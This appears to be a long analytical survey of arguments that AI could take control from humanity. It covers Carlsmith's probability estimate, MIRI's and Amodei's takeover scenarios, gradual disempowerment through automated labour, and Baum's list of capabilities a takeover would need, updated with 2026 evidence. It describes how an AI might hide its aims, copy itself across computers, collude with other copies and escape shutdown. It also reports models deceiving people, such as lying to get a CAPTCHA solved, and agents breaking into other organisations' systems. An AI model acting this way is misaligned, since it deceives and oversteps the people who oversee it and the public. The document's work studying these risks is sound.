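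A shared understanding of the danger might not be enough to prevent this. Carlsmith notes that a scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and that a scientific consensus on climate change began to form in the 1980s, yet emissions remain a problem. He admits the comparison is imperfect, since damage by AI might be faster and easier to trace to its cause. He also lists reasons for companies to be careful, including lawsuits, regulation and fear for their own safety. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a leading company will sometimes stop for at least a few days when it sees a problem.

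Preventing a takeover is difficult because every capable developer has to be careful. MIRI notes that when a cautious project halts, less cautious ones can carry on. It therefore wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The first step it proposes is an "off switch", meaning the monitoring and legal powers governments would need to shut down advanced projects everywhere. Amodei shares the worry about the least responsible companies, but he prefers to begin with laws that require companies to disclose their safety practices and to add stricter rules if the evidence strengthens.

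### Gaining power and keeping it

Many attempts to gain power would fail. If a laboratory notices that a model has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, it can shut the model down. If the model has already copied itself to an unknown number of computers around the world, Carlsmith thinks removing it might be very hard. The last step of the argument depends on how far the system's abilities exceed people's, and proponents of the argument disagree considerably on this point.

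MIRI asks readers to picture a powerful AI as, at a minimum, a nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think 10,000 times faster than we do. They would do nearly 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that their technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time. But it expects such an AI to need fewer experiments, to hide or make itself indispensable until it could take control, and to try several plans at once.

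People might then die even if the system did not aim to kill them, just as species died out when humans took their land. MIRI suggests that a superintelligence might take land and energy, and that its industry might heat the planet until people could not live here. It might also remove people because they could build a rival superintelligence.

Amodei describes a less extreme scenario, in which a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might have 50 million members, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and take ten actions in the time we take one. He thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that this is too modest, because Amodei's essay implicitly assumes that progress mostly stops at about that level.

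Carlsmith is the most cautious of them about this step. A system that outperforms every individual may still be weaker than humanity as a whole, especially if people have help from other AI systems they can trust. It might also lack computing power, or data it could get only from slow experiments in the physical world. The obstacles RAND identified apply here too, because somebody has to maintain the machines. Amodei and MIRI answer that AI could build robots or other machinery to do this work. Perhaps it could, but nobody has yet seen a system build and maintain its own industrial base, so this part of the case rests almost entirely on extrapolation.

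One reason for optimism is the economic principle of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trading with someone who is worse. A superintelligence might therefore find it worthwhile to keep people around. MIRI replies that the principle applies only as long as trade is more beneficial than taking the other side's resources. When cars replaced horses for transport, people slaughtered many of the surplus horses for glue instead of finding them other work.

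#### Whether copies would cooperate

A takeover by millions of copies of a model seems to require that they cooperate. Whether they have reason to do so, rather than compete or report one another, depends on what each copy wants. If every copy wants Boracay's sand counted, none of them cares which one does the counting, and Bostrom noted that software agents of this kind need not care about their own survival as individuals. If each copy wants only to finish its own task, their goals conflict as soon as they need the same computer.

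Amodei doubts that different AI systems would keep one another in check, because companies train them in similar ways and the methods may fail in all of them at once. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this idea to a few children governing a city of sociopaths by rewarding those who inform on the others. The arrangement lasts only until the sociopaths can take the rewards for themselves.

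The evidence from real systems is mixed. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2026 that agents can work together efficiently but have trouble treating one another as independent, long-lived peers when nobody is clearly in charge. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* points out that companies are training agents to coordinate on large programming tasks, and that it would be odd if those agents then cooperated only with people. In July 2026, separately run copies of an OpenAI model organised themselves without being told to (Rodriguez, 2026).

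Misaligned models may not need to cooperate with each other to take control. Carlsmith observes that no single person or government rules the world and people compete constantly, but chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. Many rival AI systems could leave humanity in the same position.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the world by 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied these probabilities.

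| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks which bring power, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
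| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He did not think that a trillion dollars of damage, which he compared to about six Hurricane Katrinas, would automatically lead to disempowerment. He put the chance of disempowerment at that point below one half, because people would have strong reasons to respond.

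The result is very sensitive to the two premises Carlsmith rated at 40%, which concern the difficulty of building safe systems and the failure to contain the damage. Raising both to 60% increases the total to 11.6%, and lowering both to 20% reduces it to 1.3%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

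In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Much of what has happened since bears on the first two premises. Companies now compete to sell agents, and some models outperform nearly everyone at parts of mathematics and programming. Treating both premises as certain and leaving the other figures unchanged gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 9.9%. It would be hasty to treat that as an updated forecast, because people have also learned a good deal since 2022 about alignment and how companies respond to failures.

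#### Whether multiplying premises distorts the answer

Carlsmith's method does not treat the premises as independent, because each probability assumes that the previous premises are true. It can still produce a number that is too low, because people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true and hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% will give a ten-premise argument at most a 35% chance, however good it is. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, for example if a company deployed a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

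*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a deeper objection, similar to one by Soares. Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one could ask instead what has to go right for humanity to become safe. Suppose that safety requires a solution to alignment, its adoption by every leading developer and a way to stop reckless groups from building their own systems. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three is only 51%. The remaining 49% is far higher than Carlsmith's 5% estimate for catastrophe, but it is the chance of not reaching safety, and somebody would still have to show how often that ends in catastrophe.

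The method can also overestimate the risk. If each of Carlsmith's first five figures were a quarter too high, his answer would be about three times too high. He knew that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. He also had a general doubt about the scenario, because detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong in ways their authors never considered. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, since he had grown used to the longer version.

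### How much of this concerns language models

Two parts of the argument already apply to current models. Companies train LLMs by rewarding behaviour without being able to choose or inspect the goals that result, and they are under pressure to release the models. The parts about power-seeking and deception during tests partly apply, since agents can do both to some extent in a single task. Keeping up a deception for months while people are looking for it, or taking control in a way people could not reverse, would require more capable models. Axios lists what models would still need to do much better, including planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

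Most people who hold this view accept that division. MIRI's 90% is about superintelligence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) discusses hypothetical systems with general intelligence, trained in much the same way as today's models. Amodei expects his country of geniuses to be similar in form to current LLMs, and in January 2026 he thought it might be only one or two years away. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed against humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. There may be time to correct the methods if the systems in between fail in ways that people can see and survive, but there may be very little if those systems improve within months.

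A few people accept the argument that superintelligence could take control but doubt that it will come from LLMs. *Foom & Doom 1* takes this position and estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance disagree, or at least talk as if LLMs were on a smooth path to superintelligence. If the minority is right, the takeover argument could be correct but apply to a different kind of AI, which LLMs might help researchers invent.

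## The view that replacing human labour could end human control

The takeover argument depends on an AI system that seeks power. People might also lose control to systems that do every job as instructed, because much of ordinary people's influence comes from being needed. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI could do all their work more cheaply, companies and governments would have less reason to care what most people want.

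Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out this worry in detail in *Position*, the conference version of a longer paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their account, nobody has to plan the outcome, and each step may look sensible to the people who take it.

### Six claims

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly serve human interests today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
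2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these institutions can't run without human work and thought.
3. The less the institutions rely on people, the weaker both kinds of influence become, and the further the institutions may drift from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than people do and so make the harm worse.
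5. Drift in one area speeds up drift in others, as when a rich industry uses its money to change the law and then grows richer under the new one.
6. If this goes on in many areas at once, people will become unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Most of the argument depends on the idea that people are protected because their labour is needed. This protection is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

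### Following one wage

Suppose an accountant earns $60,000 a year, pays $12,000 in taxes, spends $45,000 and saves the rest. Her taxes give the government a reason to keep her healthy, maintain the roads she drives on and educate the children who will replace her. Her spending gives shops and builders a reason to offer what she wants. She also has political influence beyond her vote, because a government that drives its accountants to strike or emigrate loses revenue and services it depends on.

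Suppose a company replaces an accountant who earns $60,000 a year with software that costs $5,000. The AI company receives the $5,000, and the remaining $55,000 goes to the employer's owners or, if competition forces prices down, to its customers. The firm produces as much as before. The accountant can still vote, but she can no longer threaten to stop working. The government now has to collect its money from companies and their owners, which gives it more reason to please them. If the owners spend their gain on computing power instead of food and houses, other businesses will shift towards supplying computing power too.

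A worker replaced by a machine may find another job, as long as there is work that people still do better than machines. The argument is about what happens when machines have replaced nearly everyone. Kulveit and colleagues put the US labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, at about 60%, and consumer spending at about 70% of GDP. Most Americans therefore influence what the economy produces mainly by spending their wages.

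*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts similar changes in politics and culture. A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers who will obey, but automated forces would not refuse. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, criticises much of the paper's argument but thinks it makes a great point about culture. Until now, an ideology that kept people from working or staying alive would have weakened any society that adopted it. A society that no longer needed its people's work could adopt such an ideology without falling behind its rivals.

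### Losing influence and losing the means to live

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking share of the world's resources but may still live well. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs. If the world economy grew a hundredfold while the share people controlled fell from 100% to 2%, they would have twice as much as before but very little say in what happened. If their share fell to 0.5%, they would have half as much.

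The sixth claim is that disempowerment so complete that people might not survive it would be an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues think the decline could go that far because it would be global and permanent, and because people need a lot of resources to flourish. Farms take up land and water that an automated industry could use for something else, and people with little money or influence might be unable to keep them. But Kulveit and colleagues also count an irreversible loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, even if people remain comfortable. Whether that would be a catastrophe is a question of value, which the earlier case of prosperous humans with no influence also raised.

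*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three mechanisms of disempowerment that the philosopher Bales distinguished. AI systems might exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). A rich population with no say in its future would be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. The paper also explores how humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A patient, for instance, can refuse an operation or choose another surgeon, even though she doesn't direct the surgeon's hands. By that standard, handing work to AI is dangerous mainly when people can no longer take the work back.

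### States that live on oil

Some governments already depend little on their people's work because they live on income from oil or minerals. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, treat them as a warning. Countries with abundant natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, which economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine blame rulers' incentives, since a ruler who lives on oil income gains little from building schools when better-educated citizens would not increase the supply of oil. AI could put every government in this position if a few companies and their data centres replaced millions of workers as its source of revenue.

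Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes averaged 11.5% of government revenue across the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Drago and Laine write that the curse is taking hold when other countries' revenue looks more like that of these three.

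The figures in *The Intelligence Curse* also show a weakness in the test. Norway and Congo depend on their resources to nearly the same degree, but Norway is one of the wealthiest countries in the world, while nearly three-quarters of Congo's people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A government's source of revenue shows how strongly it is tempted to neglect its people, but not whether it will do so.

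Dictatorships with similar resource income have also treated their citizens differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, each under a ruler who had been in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that credible threats of revolt pushed rulers such as Oman's to build welfare states. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but Oman's mortality figures make that hard to believe.

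Norway escaped the resource curse, according to Drago and Laine, because it was a stable democracy with a capable bureaucracy before it found oil. It saved the oil money in a fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that states which were already fairly democratic did not. This gives established democracies some reason for hope, but offers little to people who now live under dictators.

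However, Norwegians still go to work, and about 70% of their government's revenue comes from something other than oil. No oil state has made its whole population's labour unnecessary, so even Norway's success doesn't show that a democracy would survive this change. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil because a dictator with oil still needs human soldiers and clerks. Saudi Arabia also has to develop other industries to prepare for the end of oil, whereas AI won't run out.

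The comparison can also exaggerate the danger. An oil field can stay profitable for decades, but an AI company keeps its income only while its rivals can't offer something as good for less. Competition might pass much of the gain on to customers through lower prices, which would help only people who had some other income.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues describe a decline that could continue while every factory and ministry went on working. By contrast, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes an accumulative catastrophe, in which smaller harms weaken society over many years until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She distinguishes this from a decisive catastrophe, which comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking control.

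The trigger may be a shock that a healthy society would survive. Suppose a serious shock strikes once a year. If society has a 99.9% chance of recovering from each one, its chance of surviving 50 years is about 95%. If other harms have lowered the chance of recovery to 98%, that falls to about 36%, even though the shocks are no worse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. People can no longer tell real news from fabricated news, governments watch their citizens constantly, and attackers can get into critical networks through household devices. The world economy has split into American and Chinese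 blocs.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Disinformation makes it harder for people to cooperate to restore order, governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Unemployment contributes to this collapse because, together with the other harms, it leaves society less able to cope with the attack.

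Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption would spread, but not that it would last, since economies recovered. She claims only that her scenario could end in irreversible collapse.

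If she is right that harms can combine in this way, though, governments need to do more than watch the most advanced models. She proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses that could bring down the whole system. She also rejects a sharp distinction between existential risks and the social harms that critics accuse people like Coxon of neglecting, because those harms may be an early stage of an existential risk.

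### Resistance

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit's group leave out conflict. He says they describe plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, and that they portray people as bystanders in their own disempowerment.

Workers have fought back against machines before. English textile workers, the Luddites, revolted against power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise, and Jedlička notes that American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on its use. He also doubts that any loss of control would be global. The European Union has traditionally protected workers,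 and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, so the speed and effects of AI's spread will probably differ across regions.

The early machine-breakers had little lasting success, however, even though they had a kind of power that full automation would remove. Strikes hurt employers who need workers, and a crowd in the street forces soldiers to decide whether to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolution. If so, resistance would have the best chance while employers and governments still need people, which is also when the danger is hardest to see.

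Jedlička thinks that people may act in time because they can see the technology coming. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations are strong enough to redirect the development or use of AI. The September 2026 calls for a slowdown partly fit this description, since they came from fear of what the next systems might do, but they did not stop development. Jedlička admits that current protests are too small to halt AI, that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out. His objection gives a reason to think a smooth, unopposed decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win.

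### Owners and officials

Davidson's main objection is that if wages disappeared, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. AI systems own nothing by default, and if they did earn wages, governments could tax away more than half. Shareholders would still own their shares, and politicians would still hold office. He therefore expects the process to concentrate power among a few people rather than take it from everyone. He guesses that all humans losing power even though AI is aligned is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

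Davidson's objection, if it succeeds, mostly changes who ends up in control, which is little comfort to anyone outside the small group. A permanent worldwide oligarchy would count as an existential catastrophe on several definitions, even if humans ran it.

Kulveit answered in the discussion of Davidson's essay that formal power can become empty. Britain still collects taxes through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the monarch, who in earlier centuries had a large say in setting taxes and could spend the money, can now hardly do either. David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, made a similar comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the enormous new wealth that followed.

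One participant in the discussion replied that the history of monarchy looks more like a series of violent takeovers than a gradual decline. Charles I was executed after he defied Parliament, and James II lost his throne. The reply is convincing about kings, but less so about the English aristocrats in Duvenaud's example, who fell behind as a new source of wealth emerged, without anyone overthrowing them.

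Kulveit adds that it matters whom an institution's AI serves. If a government's systems serve the state itself, ministers may find themselves approving decisions they have no real power to refuse. If the systems obey the president personally, a republic could turn into a dictatorship. Davidson doesn't see why the people in charge wouldn't notice the first problem and change the systems' goals. He thinks only dozens of people would control the leading governments and companies, and that dealing with one another repeatedly would make it easier for them to cooperate. One of Kulveit's co-authors responded that some leaders might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI take over afterwards. Leaders who refused would have to compete with those who accepted.

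### Redistribution instead of wages

A government could pay people who no longer earn wages, but it would need a new source of money. Irwin and colleagues use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of GDP that a government can raise by taxing work:

maximum share = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5 and the labour share is 60%, the maximum is about 46% of GDP. If the labour share falls to 10%, the maximum falls to about 9.5%, and no increase in income tax could make up the difference.

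Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study a token tax, which is a tax on the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It would apply only to final customers, and a 10% rate would raise 10 cents on every $1 of tokens they bought. The money would go to the country where they used the AI, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. The proposal isn't ready for use, partly because nobody has worked out how to tax a person who runs a model on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues still urge governments to pass such laws early, while governments depend enough on their citizens to want to.

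Davidson suggests giving people capital rather than an allowance. The state would tax AI and give everyone a sum that they would have to invest, and they could spend only the interest. Norway's fund holds about $300,000 per person, which would yield about $9,000 a year at an assumed return of 3%. That is much less than a Norwegian salary, though people might receive far more if AI had made the economy richer.

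Either scheme could prevent absolute disempowerment by keeping people fed and housed, but neither would restore the protection people have when their labour is needed. A worker who loses her savings can still earn, but a pensioner who loses her pension may be left with nothing. If everyone lived like a pensioner, everyone would rely on the state to enforce property rights and keep paying. Voters in a healthy democracy could insist on that, but if the state stopped listening to them, they would have no labour to withhold. Drago and Laine also warn that a country that taxed AI to fund a basic income might fall behind countries that didn't.

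### Assistants that serve their users

AI might help people keep their influence. Davidson argues that if everyone had a truthful and very capable assistant, it would warn them that they were losing power and help them agree on what to do. A gradual process would also leave more time to respond than a sudden takeover.

Such assistants would help voters whose votes still counted. But they couldn't restore the bargaining power the accountant had when her employer needed her, even if they could explain exactly how she was losing influence and write an excellent letter to her representative.

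People might not get truthful assistants in any case. Davidson tries to make the best case against his own view by imagining some 20 leading AI companies in several rival parts of the world. In his scenario, customers prefer assistants that flatter them, so companies sell those. The AI systems don't seek power, but they increasingly spend resources on aims worthless to people. Countries can't agree to stop, because no one could trust the deal unless each country let a rival's AI inspect its systems. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he expected, but he still doubts it, partly because the companies' employees would have strong reasons to want honest advice.

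He also thinks that the most convincing versions of the argument depend either on misalignment or on a few people gaining power. Kulveit disagrees, but the two mean different things by alignment. For Kulveit, an aligned system does roughly what its developer wants and approves of, so alignment in this sense is not enough to protect everyone else. For example, if a developer wanted subscriptions, an assistant that flattered users to keep them subscribed could count as aligned and still leave them with a false picture of their own position.

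### How much automation the argument needs

Humanity would lose its bargaining power altogether only if AI and robots did nearly everything that companies, armies and governments now need people for, at lower cost. Drago and Laine expect that people might earn money from manual work until robots improve. They don't think parents' preference for human teachers would help much, because parents without an income couldn't pay a teacher, and a government that didn't need educated workers would have less reason to fund schools.

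Most people could lose their bargaining power well before AI replaces all human labour. If a data centre depended on 20 electricians, they could shut it down by refusing to work and might become very well paid. Millions of former office workers would have no similar leverage. Kasirzadeh's scenario requires even less automation, with about 60% of the old jobs remaining, but it also requires several other things to go badly wrong at the same time.

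Current models are far from replacing people to this extent. They write most of Anthropic's code, but a language model can't lay bricks, nurse a patient or patrol a street without a capable robot. Taxes on labour are still governments' largest source of revenue. Irwin and colleagues take the danger seriously, but they limit their proposal to a stage in which people are still the main consumers. They leave aside an economy in which AI both produces and consumes, because only the most extreme forecasts include it.

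Because the process would be gradual, some of its effects could appear long before humans lost control. Labour's share of income should fall, taxes should shift from wages to profits, and officials should become unable to do their work without AI. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing, and they propose limits on AI's influence and ways to strengthen people's. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Labour's share of income can fall for other reasons, so a fall would not prove them right, but it would count against them if the share held steady while AI took over more and more tasks.

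## Whether current models have the abilities a takeover would need

Most people who fear a takeover expect it to come from systems more capable than today's. Researchers can partly check the size of the gap by listing the abilities a takeover would require and testing models for each one. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, did this for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and similar systems and concluded that they did not come close. Models have improved so much since then that his list of abilities is now more useful than his conclusion.

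### Baum's equation

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, defines a takeover catastrophe as an event in which AI systems gain control of the world and then use that control disastrously. Control here means that people can no longer shut the systems down or decide their own fate. His equation has one factor for each part:

R = P<sub>T</sub>(C<sub>1</sub>, …, C<sub>6</sub>) × P<sub>K</sub>(C<sub>7</sub>).

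The risk of a catastrophic takeover is the probability that a system is able to take over, multiplied by the probability that a catastrophic takeover follows if it is able. To use invented figures, if the first probability is 1% and the second is 10%, the risk is 0.1%. If new skills raised the first probability to 20%, the risk would rise to 2%, even if the system's goals were no worse than before.

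The letters C<sub>1</sub> to C<sub>7</sub> stand for seven characteristics:

1. *Self-improvement*: the system can increase its own abilities, for example by obtaining more computing power or rewriting its code.
2. *Strategy*: it can plan for distant goals in a complex world that contains intelligent opponents.
3. *Social manipulation*: it can get people and institutions to help it, whether or not they realise they are helping.
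4. *Hacking*: it can exploit security flaws to pursue its goals despite human opposition.
5. *Technology research*: it can create new technologies that give it power over people.
6. *Economic productivity*: it can earn money to buy what it needs, or automate the economy until people are no longer necessary.
7. *Dangerous goals*: it has aims that would lead it to take over and cause a catastrophe.

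Baum took the six abilities from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He warns that they may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover. He keeps his descriptions brief so that nobody can use the list as a guide to building a dangerous system.

The equation can't produce a number because nobody knows how the six abilities combine. They also reinforce one another. Persuasion can help with hacking, for example, when an attacker talks an employee into revealing a password. A system that excelled at five of the abilities but couldn't plan might be harmless, while one that was fairly good at all six might not be.

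### The verdict of 2024

Baum thought strategy was probably the most important ability, and the models did worst at it. In one test he cites, researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. It gave "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we".

Models showed early signs of self-improvement. In one experiment, they generated a million programming problems with solutions and got better at programming by training on them. But such gains were limited to narrow fields, and overall progress came from companies' investment in computing power, hardware and software. Baum wrote that it would be a much bigger concern if existing LLMs were doing most of the leading research on LLMs.

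In hacking and technology research, people directed the work and used the models as tools. Models built for science were unreliable. Meta withdrew one, called Galactica, after three days because it made up findings.

Models looked more capable of social manipulation and economically productive work. GPT-4 had reportedly persuaded a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have impaired vision. More advanced models also did better at a game in which one player secretly kills the others. But the models still made up facts, and the companies running them were losing a lot of money.

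Baum found the evidence on dangerous goals ambiguous. A system trained to choose the best next word might in theory seize the world's resources to choose words better. Or it might have no notion of a world outside its text, in which case it probably couldn't take over.

He put the probability that current LLMs could take over at "low—perhaps very low". He didn't put it at zero, because models might have abilities nobody had noticed, a takeover might require less than people thought, and a model might be hiding what it could do.

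### The six abilities in 2026

| Ability | Baum's finding in 2024 | Findings by December 2026 | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Gains in narrow fields; people drive progress | Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI | Continued progress without human researchers |
| Strategy | Fails at basic planning | Completes well-defined tasks that take a person a working week | Sound judgement on open-ended work; plans that last months |
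| Social manipulation | Some skill at deception, limited by errors | Becomes more convincing through training, even when its answers are no more accurate | Complex deception that lasts in the real world |
| Hacking | A tool for human attackers | Breaks into real systems without a person directing each step | Keeping control of systems while defenders fight back |
| Technology research | A tool for human scientists | Solves open problems in mathematics | Developing a physical technology by itself |
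| Economic productivity | Useful but error-prone; developers lose money | Writes most of the code at a leading laboratory | Matching good employees across ordinary office work |

#### Self-improvement

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees, studied internal data, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

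The estimate is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Reasonable changes to the analysis gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors.

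It is harder to say how much of the acceleration comes from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate of about 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Anthropic's own estimate of the speed-up was similar. It told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", but in the private version of the same report it called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

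This is a large change since 2024, but it is not yet the self-improvement on Baum's list, because people still run the research. Suppose a project takes ten months, and models become able to do 80% of the work instantly while people need two months for the rest. The project is five times faster, but it can't get faster still until models can do the remaining work too. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one, is less than a year away. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

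#### Strategy and judgement

METR also measures the length of the tasks models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. In METR's original method, a model's "time horizon" was the task length at which it succeeded in half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that rate continued for a year, the length would reach about ten weeks.

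A model with a time horizon of a week can't necessarily be trusted with a week's work. If a plan required success at five week-long tasks, and the model had a 50% chance at each, the plan would work about 3% of the time.

The models did much worse when the tasks required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning has worked best where a computer can check the answer.

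A takeover would depend heavily on a system's judgement about whom to deceive, when to act openly and whether an apparent opportunity was a trap. The system might not learn that it had judged wrongly until people shut it down. It could practise parts of the plan, such as breaking into a computer, but a realistic simulation of the whole plan would be hard to build.

Models have become far better at learning unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the aim by experimenting. When the organisers released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored below 1%. By the autumn, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-4's results with reversed sentences now seem outdated as evidence. However, the games have no intelligent opponent trying to stop the player, which is an important part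 of Baum's definition of strategy.

#### Social manipulation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at convincing people that the answers were correct, although the answers were not correct more often.

Models have been less impressive at outright lying. In a game, one system told another player that it hadn't answered because it was on the phone with its girlfriend. In the laboratory studies the report covers, models that behaved deceptively usually made basic mistakes or were caught by researchers.

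This is somewhat reassuring, because a system planning a takeover would have to hide its aim. But it could argue openly for something reasonable-sounding, such as access to more computers, and hide only the reason. It would also need to persuade only a few people in the right jobs, not the public. None of these examples shows that a model could get an engineer to break a safety rule, which is harder than convincing someone that an answer is correct.

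#### Hacking

Baum's main reassurance about hacking, that people directed it, no longer holds. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, found that no human directed the individual steps when OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to Veiga, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. Veiga adds that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

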